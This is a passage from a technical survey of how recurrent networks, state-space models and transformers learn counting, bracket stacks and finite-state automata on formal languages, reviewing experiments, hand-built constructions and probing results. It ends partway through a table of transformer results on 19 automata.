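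Weiss and colleagues also tested the networks on strings that match or nearly match the pattern, of the form a^(n+i) b^(n+j), with n up to 200 and i and j between −2 and 2. The LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87.0 per cent. On the a^n b^n c^n version, they scored 98.6 and 86.9 per cent. If i and j are equally likely to be any of the five integers from −2 to 2, only a fifth of the two-letter strings belong to the language, so rejecting every string would score 80 per cent. With three letters, rejecting every string would score 96 per cent, which is better than the GRU and 2.6 points below the LSTM.

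A plot provides only correlational evidence, and the one from Grant and colleagues' LSTM suggested the wrong units. The errors of Weiss and colleagues' LSTM strengthen the case for a counter. After n = 256, it predicted exactly one b too many, as a counter that had drifted by one would.

### Saturated networks as counter machines

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, made the idea of saturation exact. Multiply all of a network's weights by N and let N grow without limit. Every gate then becomes 0 or 1, and every g becomes −1 or +1. The LSTM's update reduces to

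c_t = a · c_(t−1) + b, where a is 0 or 1 and b is −1, 0 or 1

After n symbols, each LSTM cell holds an integer between −n and n, so k cells can hold at most (2n + 1)^k combinations of values. In the same limit, k units of a simple recurrent network can hold at most 2^k combinations, and each GRU unit can take at most three values. These bounds don't depend on n, so simple recurrent networks and GRUs become finite-state machines.

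Saturated LSTMs can recognise every language recognised by a simplified counter machine whose counter updates depend only on the current symbol. Merrill showed that they recognise only languages that a machine can process in one step per symbol with about log n bits of memory. Merrill's paper originally called these the real-time counter languages, but he later corrected this because the claim depends on how one defines a counter machine. Saturated LSTMs are therefore similar to counter machines but don't exactly match a single standard definition.

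Merrill trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with two hidden units, to predict the next symbol in strings a^n b^n c. He used n from 5 to 1,000 for training and from 2,000 to 2,200 for testing. To predict the final c, a network has to detect when the number of b's equals the number of a's. All three types predicted every c correctly and scored at least 99.9 per cent over all symbols. Merrill suggests that the GRUs of Weiss and colleagues did worse because they were trained to accept or reject whole strings, which gives a weaker training signal than predicting each symbol.

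He then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the recurrent state at each step. The LSTM's overall accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent, while the simple recurrent network's fell to 49.9 and the GRU's to 53.9. Both of these networks still got every c right, but so would a network that predicted c after every b, and it would get about half of all symbols wrong. One would expect this fall if these networks squeeze the count into a limited space. Two units between −1 and 1 span a square with sides of length 2. Even if 2,200 counts were spread evenly over it, neighbouring counts would be about 0.04 apart, less than half the standard deviation of the noise.

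These scores do not show that any of the networks counted exactly. The test strings have more than 4,000 symbols, so a network with 99.9 per cent accuracy could still make about four errors per string, such as predicting c slightly too early as well as at the right place.

### Brackets and several counters

The languages a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n are easy in one respect, because each counter switches from rising to falling only once. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun and colleagues therefore studied Dyck-1, where bracket depth can rise and fall repeatedly. They trained ten networks of each type, with three hidden units each, on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. At every position the network had to predict the set of legal next symbols, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

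On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, nine of the ten LSTMs made no errors and the other made one error in 5,000 strings. The GRUs had a median accuracy of 84.38 per cent and ranged from 67.68 to 95.58. Simple recurrent networks had a median of 7.19 per cent and did poorly even on strings of the training length.

Suzgun and colleagues also found that an LSTM with one hidden unit can learn Dyck-1. Their plot shows its cell value rising on each opening bracket and falling on each closing bracket. This is much stronger evidence of counting than a similar plot from a larger network, where some units can track the count while the output relies on others. An LSTM with one unit can store the depth only in its cell value, because its output h is just a gated version of that value.

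Shuffle-k needs a separate counter for each bracket type, and two hidden units were enough for Shuffle-2. In a Shuffle-6 network with eight units, the cell values of six units rose and fell with the depths of the six bracket types. In some networks, other units counted the symbols read so far, which does not help with the task. The same training method failed on Dyck-2, where separate counts are not enough.

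### Drift

The trained LSTMs clearly count, but their counters are not exact. The main reason is that a sigmoid gate approaches 1 without reaching it, so the cell loses a small fraction of its value at every step. Suppose f stays at a constant value just below 1, and each symbol adds or subtracts exactly one. After n a's the cell holds (1 − f^n)/(1 − f), which is less than n. After n b's it holds

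−(1 − f^n)² / (1 − f)

instead of zero. For f = 0.999 this gives:

| n | Cell after the a's | Cell after the b's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.96 | −0.10 |
| 22 | 21.8 | −0.47 |
| 100 | 95.2 | −9.1 |
| 1,000 | 632 | −400 |

While the error is small, it is roughly −n²(1 − f), so doubling the length quadruples it. For any bracket string, the size of the error is about (1 − f) times the sum of the depths at all positions, so depth matters more than length. The string a^50 b^50 has a depth sum of 2,500, whereas 50 pairs of `()` have the same length but a depth sum of only 50. A network can therefore do very well on long Dyck-1 strings that stay shallow and still fail on a^n b^n.

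A second type of error arises when the steps up and down differ in size. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a unit that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. After n of each, the unit ends at +0.01n, so the error grows in proportion to n. This error has the opposite sign to the one caused by a leak, so the network predicts too many b's instead of too few.

Researchers have observed errors in both directions. The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues required an extra b when n exceeded 256, which suggests unequal steps. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, trained an LSTM on a^n b^n that handled every n up to 72 and then began to accept strings with one b too few. Its main counting unit did not reach 73 and finished slightly below zero, as a leaky counter would. Lan and colleagues could not tell what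 the LSTM's other two units contributed.

Training does little to correct a small leak. The longest training string in this experiment had n = 21, and at that length a gate of 0.999 causes an error of only 0.43, which still rounds to zero. Keeping the error below one half at n = 1,500 requires a gate within about 0.0000002 of 1, and no training string is long enough to require that precision.

### Exact counters and training objectives

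Lan and colleagues chose this last network from 3,360 that they had trained with different amounts of data, random seeds, starting weights and safeguards against overfitting. It had the lowest loss on strings with n from 22 to 71, but it failed at n = 73. Its accuracy for n up to 1,500 was 77.3 per cent, counting each predictable symbol separately, and most b's in a long string are easy to predict.

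For comparison, Lan and colleagues built an LSTM of the same size by hand, following the recipe of Weiss and colleagues, with biases of 127 on the f and i gates. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gate rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17.3, so the cells keep their previous values without loss. Two of the three cells hold a constant 1, and the third holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. The output gate selects the relevant cell at each stage of the string. The network gives the correct probabilities for every n they tested, and they argue that it does so for any n.

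To investigate why training does not find such a network, Lan and colleagues compared the two networks under several training objectives. Cross-entropy measures how well a network predicts the training strings. L1 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularization adds one proportional to the sum of their squares. Minimum description length (MDL) instead adds the number of bits needed to write down the network. Each weight is written as a fraction, so 2/5 takes 13 bits, while a weight with many significant digits takes far more. The table gives the lowest loss that Lan and colleagues found near each network, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 for L1 and L2.

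| Objective | Hand-built LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The trained and correct networks have nearly the same cross-entropy because long strings are rare in the training data. The trained network scores much better than the correct one under L1 and L2, and worse only under MDL.

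The size of the gap is partly due to the choice of 127. Weights of about 17.5 would saturate the gates just as well in 32-bit arithmetic. Scaling all the weights down by that ratio would reduce the L1 loss to about 35 and the L2 loss to about 700. Both would still be higher than the trained network's, so the ranking probably does not depend on that choice. L1 and L2 penalise the large weights that keep the counter from leaking.

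Lan and colleagues also checked whether the hand-built network is at least a local optimum, by changing its weights along two random directions and recording the loss on a grid. The MDL loss was lowest at the network itself, but the L1 and L2 losses were lower at nearby points. With L2, the network at the best nearby point still scored 99.87 per cent. With L1, it scored 100, 96.23 or 0 per cent, depending on the strength of the penalty. A grid in two directions covers very little of the weight space, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a different exact counter could be an optimum under L1 or L2, or that an inexact network could have an even lower MDL score. El-Naggar and colleagues obtained a stronger result in 2023 for simple recurrent networks with max(0, x) units. They derived the conditions for exact counting and found that they do not match the optima of common loss functions.

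Gradient descent cannot minimise MDL because its loss surface is jagged. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) instead used a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks at random and keeps the better ones. The search covered small recurrent networks with any arrangement of units and started from exact solutions to a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and Dyck-1. With MDL, it kept these solutions or found equally good ones. In a separate experiment, they applied gradient descent to exact networks for the same languages, and the weights drifted away from the solution with L1, L2 or no penalty. On Dyck-1, the test loss rose from 0.8 per cent above the theoretical optimum to 5.0 per cent with L1 and 4.4 per cent with L2.

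This confirms that gradient descent does not preserve the exact probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about counting. Without a penalty, the test loss on a^n b^n rose only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent above the optimum. The test for a^n b^n includes strings a thousand steps longer than any in training, but they barely affect the loss because they are weighted by their probability. The test strings for Dyck-1 have at most ten symbols. A network could therefore lose the ability to count to 1,000 without visibly changing these scores, or keep that ability while its probabilities change.

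### Closer counterexamples

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, make a broader attack on the counter hypothesis. They argue that recurrent networks mostly work as state machines and that easy counterexamples have hidden this. They trained LSTMs to classify strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, using ten random seeds. For comparison, they froze other LSTMs at their random starting weights and trained only the output layer. They also trained second-order networks, the type from the early extraction experiments. The average accuracies on a^n b^n c^n were:

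| Counterexamples | LSTM | LSTM with frozen random weights | Second-order network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 99.3% | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Valid strings with up to a quarter of the symbols edited | 90.2% | 78.6% | 97.3% |
| Near misses such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n | 74.4% | 74.5% | 82.1% |

High accuracy on random strings does not show that a network has learned to count, because networks with an untrained recurrent layer reached 93 per cent on strings up to twelve times longer than those in training. On near misses, fully trained LSTMs did no better on average than those with frozen random weights. But the best of the ten trained LSTMs reached 87.5 per cent, compared with 75.6 for the best frozen one, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed.

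Dave and colleagues give two explanations. One is that h saturates, so the output layer cannot distinguish neighbouring counts. This is true of high counts, but a recogniser only has to separate zero from nonzero counts, and tanh does that well. If a string ends with a counter at −2, h is −0.96 instead of 0. Their other explanation fits the data better. In plots of an LSTM trained on Dyck-1, the cell counted consecutive opening brackets, but the count collapsed when a closing bracket arrived, so the network had not learned a working counter.

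The results of Dave and colleagues seem to contradict the near-perfect Dyck-1 results of Suzgun and colleagues, but the networks were trained differently. Suzgun and colleagues gave theirs the correct set of next symbols at every position, while Dave and colleagues gave one accept-or-reject label per string. Merrill suspected that the same difference explained why his GRUs did better than those of Weiss and colleagues. The results of Dave and colleagues are good evidence that training on whole-string labels often fails to produce a counter, and that this failure cannot be detected by measuring accuracy against random strings. They do not overturn the evidence for counters in networks trained with denser feedback.

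### Counting in state-space models

State-space models are newer recurrent networks that computers can train in parallel. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write the update of each layer as

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t−1) + B(x_t)

where the multiplication applies to each unit separately. This is close to the LSTM's cell update, except that the gate A and the increment B depend only on the layer's current input and not on its previous state. Setting A to 1, and B to +1 on an opening bracket and −1 on a closing bracket, gives a depth counter. Sarrof and colleagues prove that these models can keep such counts without limit, under the same assumption about precision as Weiss and colleagues. In their experiments with Mamba, a well-known model of this type, generalization to longer strings was nevertheless weaker on counting languages than on finite-state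 ones. Drift could be one cause. Mamba and similar models compute A with an exponential or sigmoid function, so a gate slightly below 1 would leak just as it does in an LSTM.

These models can count without limit, but they cannot determine whether a string of arbitrary length contains an even number of 1's, although a two-state finite-state machine can. A single unit could do this by changing sign on every 1, which requires a gate value of A = −1. In Mamba and other models whose gates depend on the input, the gates are never negative. Sarrof and colleagues prove that, with nonnegative gates, the layer's outputs converge on a long run of 1's, so they cannot keep alternating between odd and even.

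*On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) tests counting with a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and a majority task, and finite-state tracking with parity, sums modulo 5 and permutations. It trains models at a length of 128 symbols, tests them at up to 2,048 and reports the best of five runs. The best run may show that training can find a solution, but the spread between seeds in Dave and colleagues' results suggests that a typical run may be much worse.

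*Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (2025) proposes a state-space layer that can count modulo k, and combines it with Mamba. Like a rotation, a unitary update preserves the length of the state vector, so the state does not shrink as it does in a leaky counter. The paper notes that counting modulo k also helps a model approximate languages that are not finite-state. On a^n b^n, for example, a layer could rotate its state by 1/k of a full turn on each a and back on each b. The state returns to its starting point when the numbers of a's and b's match, but also when they differ by a multiple of k. With k = 1,000, such a model would accept a^n b^(n+1000), and tests on shorter strings or near misses would not distinguish it from a true counter.

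## Stacks in recurrent networks trained on several bracket types

With more than one bracket type, a network must remember the order of the open brackets as well as their number. Two types are enough to present the whole problem, because Dyck-2 can encode Dyck-k by using a group of ⌈log2 k⌉ brackets for each original bracket. This encoding makes the nesting deeper. Twenty types need groups of five, so strings nested ten deep become strings nested fifty deep.

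### Failures on unbounded Dyck-2

In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun and colleagues compared counting with stacking in two experiments that differed only in their targets. Both experiments used strings generated by the same Dyck-2 grammar. The networks had to predict the legal next symbols under the rules of Shuffle-2 in one experiment and under those of Dyck-2 in the other. All the networks had four hidden units and trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols.

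On new strings of the same lengths as the training strings, the LSTMs had a median accuracy of 100 per cent with the Shuffle-2 targets and 31.29 per cent with the Dyck-2 targets. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the median was 99.35 per cent for Shuffle-2 and 0.20 per cent for Dyck-2. No GRU or simple recurrent network exceeded 1.6 per cent on the long Dyck-2 strings. The best LSTM trained on Dyck-2 got only 52.13 per cent of its training strings right, so these networks failed to fit even the training data.

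Other researchers had reported much better scores on easier tasks. Skachkova and colleagues removed the last bracket from each Dyck-2 string and trained networks to predict it. LSTMs and GRUs did this almost perfectly. Only one bracket is still open at that point, so a network with one counter per bracket type can pick the type whose count is not zero.

In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) generated a million Dyck-2 strings of 100 symbols and trained LSTMs to choose the type of the next closing bracket. They tested closing brackets anywhere in the string. The error rate was about 1 per cent with 20 hidden units and 0.38 per cent with 50, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

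Sennhauser and Berwick then left some distances and nesting depths out of the training data. In one experiment, the number of symbols between a bracket and its partner was always 2, 6, 10 and so on in training, and the test added the distances in between. LSTMs with ten hidden units made 5.4 times as many errors on the new distances as on the familiar ones. When the training data left out every other nesting depth, the ratio was 5.9. The LSTMs generalized even less well when they trained only on short distances or shallow nesting and were tested on longer distances or deeper nesting. Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that the LSTMs had learned a statistical approximation rather than the rules of the language.

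An exact stack's error rate would not depend on distance, so these ratios are evidence against an exact stack. They are weaker evidence against an imperfect stack, because an error rate can be five times higher at one distance than at another and still be far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Sennhauser and Berwick also tried to recover earlier brackets from the state of an LSTM with 20 units, and their results were consistent with a stack. A pushdown automaton discards brackets once they are closed, so after `([()][` it would keep only the first and last. For the fourth-to-last symbol, the probe got the bracket type wrong less than 1.8 per cent of the time if the bracket still mattered, and 33 per cent of the time if it did not. Depth was harder to recover, with an average error of 1.34 levels even with 50 units. This does not count against a stack, because a network that only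 has to choose the type of a closing bracket does not need the depth.

### A bounded stack built by hand

When nesting depth is limited, a fixed number of units can store the stack. Hewitt and colleagues proved this by designing networks for Dyck-(k,m) by hand. Their LSTM divides its cell state into m slots, each of which holds either one open bracket or all zeros. Slot 1 holds the bottom of the stack. The output h exposes only the slot at the top, and the gates use h at the next step to locate the top of the stack.

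When the network reads an opening bracket, it sends the bracket to every slot, but the input gate opens only at the first free one. The forget gate stays at 1, so the older brackets stay in place. When the network reads a closing bracket, the input gate closes and the forget gate drops to 0 at the top slot, which erases the bracket stored there. The output gate then exposes the new top. With three slots, the network processes `([])` as follows.

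| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Visible in h | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | empty | empty | nothing | `(`, `[`, end |
| `(` | `(` | empty | empty | `(` in slot 1 | `(`, `[`, `)` |
| `[` | `(` | `[` | empty | `[` in slot 2 | `(`, `[`, `]` |
| `]` | `(` | empty | empty | `(` in slot 1 | `(`, `[`, `)` |
| `)` | empty | empty | empty | nothing | `(`, `[`, end |

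A simple recurrent network has no gates to hold a bracket in one slot, so its brackets move between slots. The top of the stack is always in slot 1, and the whole stack shifts down on a push and up on a pop. Because the network applies the same recurrent weight matrix at every step, it computes both shifts, each in its own half of the hidden state. The input symbol then adds a large negative number to the wrong half, which drives it to zero. This takes twice as many units as the LSTM.

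A slot needs only ⌈log2 k⌉ bits to identify one of k bracket types, but the output layer must be able to recognise each type with a weighted sum. Plain binary codes make this difficult. The code 11 has a 1 everywhere that 01 does, so a sum that detects 01 by its 1's also responds to 11. Hewitt and colleagues store each code together with its negation. The sum then counts matching bits, and only the correct type matches on all of them. A few constant units subtract the same amount from every sum. A slot therefore takes 3⌈log2 k⌉ − 1 units, and the LSTM needs

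m(3⌈log2 k⌉ − 1) = 3m⌈log2 k⌉ − m

For Dyck-(20,10), the stack has ten slots, each storing 5 bits in 14 units, for a total of 140 units. The simple recurrent network needs 280. A network with one unit for each of the roughly 10^13 possible stack contents would be impossible to build.

No design can do much better. Any network for Dyck-(k,m) must distinguish the k^m possible stacks of full depth. If it carries d units of p bits each, then 2^(dp) ≥ k^m, so

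d ≥ (m log2 k) / p

The designs of Hewitt and colleagues therefore exceed the minimum only by a constant factor if p is fixed.

Instead of using slots, a network can encode the whole stack in the digits of a fraction. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) uses this method, which dates from 1992. For two bracket types, a single number v is enough. Pushing `(` changes v to v/4 + 1/4, and pushing `[` changes it to v/4 + 3/4. On `([])`, v goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.8125, 0.25 and back to 0. The top of the stack is `[` if v is at least 0.75 and `(` if v lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

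Each open bracket uses two bits, so a 32-bit floating-point number with 24 significant bits can hold 12 brackets. A small disturbance to v would scramble the deepest brackets but leave the top one readable. In the slot design, each bracket has its own units, so no bracket would be more fragile than another.

### Longer strings and deeper strings

Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs on 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types, with a maximum nesting depth of three or five. They used their own formula to set the number of hidden units, which ranged from 6 to 100. The LSTMs closed brackets almost without error, even with stack contents that had not appeared in training.

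Even these sizes barely restrict the method a network can use. Storing five brackets of 128 types takes 35 bits, while 100 units of 32 bits each can hold 3,200. Hewitt and colleagues scored only the choice between types of closing bracket. They left out predictions of when a string may end or when the stack is full, because a counter can handle both.

Hewitt and colleagues tested on strings that were longer than the training strings but no deeper. Suzgun and colleagues changed length and depth together. Bhattamishra and colleagues separated the two. They trained LSTMs on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, either with no depth limit or with at most 10 brackets open at once, and counted a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right. The table gives average accuracies for the five best of about 56 hyperparameter settings, so a typical setting would do worse.

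| Depth of strings | Length of test strings | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 2 to 50 | 99.5% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| no limit | 52 to 100 | 75.1% | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| at most 10 | 2 to 50 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| at most 10 | 52 to 100 | 99.6% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| at most 10 | 102 to 150 | 96.0% | 89.5% | 87.0% |

The first row contradicts the results of Suzgun and colleagues, whose LSTMs failed even at the training lengths. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that they tuned their networks more thoroughly, and note that eight hidden units were enough for good results on Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 symbols. Network size may also have mattered. For two bracket types, the slot design needs two units per level, so the four units Suzgun and colleagues used would hold only two brackets, and eight units would hold only four. Unless most of the strings were very shallow,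 the eight-unit LSTMs must have stored more brackets per unit than the slot design does.

The other rows suggest that depth is the main obstacle. When depth stayed within 10, LSTMs remained accurate on Dyck-2 strings up to three times longer than any in training. In another experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues limited all strings to 100 symbols, trained on depths of up to 15 and tested on depths from 16 to 20. Accuracy declined gradually as depth increased. A network with 15 slots would fail on every string of depth 16, so the gradual decline is more consistent with a memory that degrades than with one that has a fixed number of slots. However, an average over several networks could hide sharper drops.

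Bhattamishra and colleagues also used a trained LSTM to generate every string of up to ten symbols that it accepted as valid. It produced all 1,619 Dyck-2 strings of those lengths, including the empty one, and nothing else. This is a thorough check for errors, but it provides little evidence about the mechanism. Brackets in such short strings nest at most five deep, so a finite-state machine with 63 stack states plus a reject state would produce the same list.

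### Whether trained LSTMs contain a stack

Hewitt and colleagues and Bhattamishra and colleagues both prove by explicit construction that a recurrent network can encode a bounded stack. There is also good evidence that trained LSTMs behave as if they had one on strings nested no deeper than those in training. The strongest evidence is that Hewitt and colleagues' LSTMs were accurate on new stack contents.

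A further claim is that a trained LSTM contains a stack, with identifiable parts that store individual brackets. Bhattamishra and colleagues came closest to testing this. They first trained a probe on the cell states of a trained Dyck-2 network, and it recovered the depth with 100 per cent accuracy. Sennhauser and Berwick had found depth hard to recover, but their task did not require it, whereas predicting all legal symbols requires at least detecting whether the depth is zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues also used a non-linear probe, which can extract more than a linear one. Depth is only a count, so recovering it does not show that the network stores the order of the bracket types.

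To read out the brackets themselves, Bhattamishra and colleagues attached ten linear classifiers to the LSTM's hidden state, one for each of the top ten positions of the stack. The classifiers were accurate even on strings of 52 to 150 symbols, although the training strings had at most 50. But the classifiers and the LSTM were trained together, so training directly pushed the LSTM to store the stack in a form that a linear classifier could read. The result shows that an LSTM can learn such a representation, but not whether it would do so if trained only to predict brackets. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism "is not entirely clear".

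Another approach is to measure which input brackets affect the output. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) does this for an LSTM trained on Dyck-2 and measures how well the interactions between input symbols agree with the language's rules. The agreement was perfect with one baseline, which replaces a bracket with the other type. This evidence relates inputs to outputs, but doesn't show where the network stores a bracket in between.

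An interchange intervention could test for a stack more directly. The base string could be `((` and the source `[(`, which both have depth 2 and `(` on top and differ only in the bottom bracket. A researcher would copy the part of the network's state thought to hold the bottom bracket from the source run into the base run. The network should still allow `)` and not `]` as the next symbol. After reading that `)`, it should allow `]`, whereas without the intervention it would allow `)`. Copying slot 1 of the cell state has this delayed effect in the hand-built LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues, but in a trained LSTM the researcher would first have to find the slot.

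Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor Bhattamishra and colleagues intervened on their trained networks. Singh removed a depth direction from transformers trained on counter languages, and their accuracy collapsed almost completely. A similar result in an LSTM would show that it uses depth, but not that it stores the order of the brackets.

### Networks with a built-in stack

Some recurrent networks have a separate stack as part of their architecture, so nobody has to search for it in the hidden state. Joulin and Mikolov published an influential design in 2015. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, compared it with a modified version, in which the network computes a push weight a, a pop weight 1 − a and a new value n at every step. The stack entries s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, counted from the top, then change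 to

s_0' = a·n + (1 − a)·s_1

s_i' = a·s_(i−1) + (1 − a)·s_(i+1)

With a = 1 this is an ordinary push, and with a = 0 an ordinary pop. Intermediate values mix the two, which lets gradient descent adjust a but blurs the stack's contents. Like an LSTM that counts, the network has to learn values close to the ends of the range, which here are 0 and 1.

Suzgun and colleagues trained each type of network ten times on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of 52 to 100. The mean accuracies on the test strings were:

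| Network | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without a stack | 1.39% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Joulin and Mikolov's stack network | 70.00% | 66.72% | 99.70% |
| Modified stack network | 99.99% | 80.00% | 99.85% |

The Dyck-6 results come from larger networks, whose stacks held five numbers per entry instead of one. With one number per entry, none of the stack-augmented networks that Suzgun and colleagues designed exceeded 60.38 per cent on Dyck-6.

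A built-in stack clearly helps, but networks do not always learn to use it. On Dyck-3, the modified network was perfect in eight of ten runs but scored 0 in its worst. Ordinary LSTMs can also do better than the table shows. Suzgun and colleagues trained all their networks for only three passes through the data. Bhattamishra and colleagues allowed up to 100, and their LSTMs scored 75.1 per cent on Dyck-2 strings of the same lengths, still well short of the best stack networks.

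Suzgun and colleagues also plotted the memory of a related network, which had a fixed block of memory. The contents moved one place to make room for each opening bracket and one place back for each closing bracket. A value of about 0.45 marked the bottom of the stack, which let the network detect when no closing bracket was legal. The plots are only correlational, because Suzgun and colleagues did not alter the memory during a run. But ordinary LSTMs that also had eight hidden units failed under the same training, so the successful network very likely relied on its memory.

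Balanced brackets are easy for a stack because each symbol determines whether to push or pop. In a palindrome with no marked centre, the symbols a machine has read from left to right don't determine when it should stop pushing and start popping. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton handles this by following every possibility. DuSell and Chiang (2020), in *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, built a network that simulates such an automaton and reads the top of the stack as a probability distribution taken across all its possible runs.

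This design also helped on a language that does not need nondeterminism, in which each string is followed by a centre mark and then its reverse. Merrill showed that a saturated LSTM cannot recognise this language. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the nondeterministic network predicted it much better than an ordinary LSTM and two earlier stack networks did, and learned it in far fewer training steps. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks* (DuSell and Chiang, 2021) presents an improved version, which had a lower cross-entropy than all earlier stack networks on five context-free languages and came within 0.05 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) of the theoretical minimum. Its memory is harder to interpret than the one Suzgun and colleagues plotted, because it represents many possible stacks at once.

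## Finite-state machines in transformers

A recurrent network can run a finite-state machine by updating its hidden state once per symbol. A transformer cannot do this in a single pass, because each layer reads only the output of the layer below. T updates made one after another would need T layers, and most transformers have far fewer layers than their input has symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that a transformer can compute the state after every symbol by ordering the computation differently. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than T.

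### Composing transitions in a tree

The usual example is parity, whose two-state automaton records whether the number of 1's so far is even or odd. Each symbol acts as a function on these states, with 0 keeping the state and 1 flipping it. Applying two of these functions in a row has the same effect as applying one of them. For example, 11 keeps the state, as 0 does, and 01 and 10 both flip it, as 1 does. The functions can be grouped in any way without changing the result, so a network can combine neighbouring symbols before it has computed the state they start from.

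The string `1101` corresponds to F, F, K, F. The first layer combines the first pair, F and F, into K and the second pair, K and F, into F. The second layer combines these results into a single F. That F changes the starting state "even" to "odd", which is correct because the string has three 1's.

To find the state after every symbol, each position in layer l combines its own function with the one held 2^(l−1) positions earlier.

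| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Before the first layer | F | F | K | F |
| After the first layer | F | K | F | F |
| After the second layer | F | K | K | F |
| State | odd | even | even | odd |

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with ⌈log2 T⌉ layers can simulate any finite-state machine on strings of length T. Each symbol in the string acts as a function from the machine's current state to its next state, and the transformer composes these functions over longer and longer stretches. In layer l, one attention head reads the current position and another reads the position 2^(l−1) places back. The feedforward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then composes the functions from those two positions. The stretch that each position covers doubles with every layer, so strings of 100 symbols need seven layers. The transformer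 stores a function as a list with one next state for each current state, so a machine with q states needs about 2q numbers per position.

### Counting the ones

Parity also has a faster solution that needs only one layer. If attention gives equal weight to all positions, it returns the average of the symbols, which is 3/4 for `1101`. Multiplying by the length gives 3, and the feedforward part converts 3 to "odd". (The same kind of averaging can compute bracket depth.)

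The second step is the weak point because an ordinary feedforward layer has no general rule for telling odd numbers from even ones. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the layer stores the right answer for each possible count separately, so its width grows with T. A periodic activation function such as a sine would make this unnecessary, but standard transformers don't have one.

### The algebra of the automaton

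Whether a transformer can simulate an automaton with a fixed number of layers depends on how the automaton's transition functions combine. A 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes shows that every finite-state machine can be built from a few kinds of simple parts. One kind is a memory cell that holds the last value written to it, which one attention layer can simulate by attending to the most recent write. Another is a counter modulo a prime number, such as parity. Automata that need only these two kinds are called solvable, and Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with a number of layers that depends on the automaton's states but not on the length of the string. Their theorem shows only that these transformers exist, and the width it allows is extremely large even for small automata.

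Other automata need a third kind of part. The smallest example has 60 states and tracks the even rearrangements of five objects, those that an even number of swaps can produce. No transformer with polynomial width, ordinary precision and a fixed number of layers can simulate it unless two complexity classes, TC0 and NC1, are equal, which most researchers doubt. For these automata, the minimum number of layers probably grows with log T.

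*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides the solvable automata further into levels, which it compares to what a program can do with its variables. At the lowest level, the program can set each variable only once. At the second, it can overwrite variables. At the third, it can also update a variable from its old value, as in x = x + 5, and at the fourth it can swap variables. Depth-limited bracket languages belong to the second level and parity to the third.

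According to the paper, the levels a single transformer can handle at every length depend on numerical precision. With a fixed number of bits, a standard transformer handles only the first level, although this varies somewhat with the rounding rules. With more precise arithmetic inside attention, it handles part of the second. An idealised transformer handles exactly the first three levels if its precision grows with string length and it spreads attention evenly over the best-matching positions. The one-layer solution for parity is consistent with these results because it needs a wider network for longer strings.

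### Training on 19 automata

To test whether training produces such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The networks read random strings of 100 symbols and predicted the state after each symbol. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on every automaton. For eight of the automata, the table shows the smallest number of layers that achieved this and the median run's accuracy with that many layers.

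| Automaton | States | Layers | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack for Dyck-(2,4) | 31 | 1 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Position on a line of nine squares | 9 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Sum modulo 5 | 5 | 2 | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| Rotations and reflections of a square | 8 | 3 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | 60 | 7 | 100% | 77.2% |
| Even rearrangements of four objects | 12 | 10 | 99.1% | 74.1% |
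| All rearrangements of four objects | 24 | 13 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
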